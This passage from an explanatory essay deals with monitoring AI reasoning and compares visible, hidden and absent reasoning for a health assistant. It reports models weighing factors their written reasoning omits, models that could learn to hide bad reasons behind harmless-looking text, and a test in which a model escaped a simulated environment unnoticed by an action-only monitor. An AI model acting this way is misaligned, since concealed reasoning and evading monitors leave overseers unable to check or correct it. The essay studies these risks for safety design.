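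A model may need written reasoning for one part of a task and still take other information into account within a single pass. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when considering a factor takes many consecutive passes devoted mainly to that factor. The health assistant could write out all four rules correctly and still be influenced by something it never mentions. For instance, spelling mistakes might make it more likely to decide that a user is a child, even if its reasoning refers only to the account.

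DeepSeek also often reached the right verdict on formal rule chains without naming the fact that justified it. A company therefore can't rely on the written reasoning alone. It could change one detail at a time, such as the spelling or the account type, and check whether the decision changes only when the policy requires it.

Newer models can also leave a topic out of their reasoning when told to. 凤凰网科技 reports that they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words, and that the tests don't show how often models do it without instructions. Checking a short rule chain takes far less text, so the difficulty of avoiding a topic at length offers little protection.

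### Hidden, visible or no reasoning

Companies differ in how much of their models' reasoning they reveal. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed their documentation from May 2026 and found that OpenAI gave developers only summaries. Anthropic's interface could return the full text or a summary, but it omitted the reasoning by default for the Fable and Mythos models. Google let developers view the reasoning in one of its consoles.

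| | What it protects | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Users and outside researchers can find a misapplied rule and report it | Secrets and dangerous details can reach users even if the answer is safe |
| Hidden reasoning that the company monitors | Most users can't read those details, and a monitor can stop a wrong step | Attackers may extract the text, tools can act on a false step, and outsiders can't check the reasoning |
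| No written reasoning | There is no text to leak and no written mistake to build on | The model has only a single pass to apply the rules before it starts to answer, and a monitor sees only answers and actions |

Showing users a model's reasoning could also make monitoring less reliable. Korbak and colleagues warn that companies might train models to write reasoning that looks harmless, to avoid legal trouble or embarrassment. The model could then learn to hide a bad reason instead of abandoning it. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against showing the reasoning to users.

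Leaving out the reasoning makes oversight harder. In one of the British tests, models tried to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64 percent of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The test doesn't establish how much reading the reasoning would have helped the monitor, but it shows that watching actions alone is often not enough.

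For the health assistant, hidden reasoning with a monitor is probably the best of the three. The company could still show users the one conclusion they are best placed to correct, such as "This account is in restricted mode because it belongs to a school." An adult student whom the assistant mistook for a child could then object. The Hillside student has no reason to report the opposite mistake, so the company should have its login system determine the account type before the model starts to reason.
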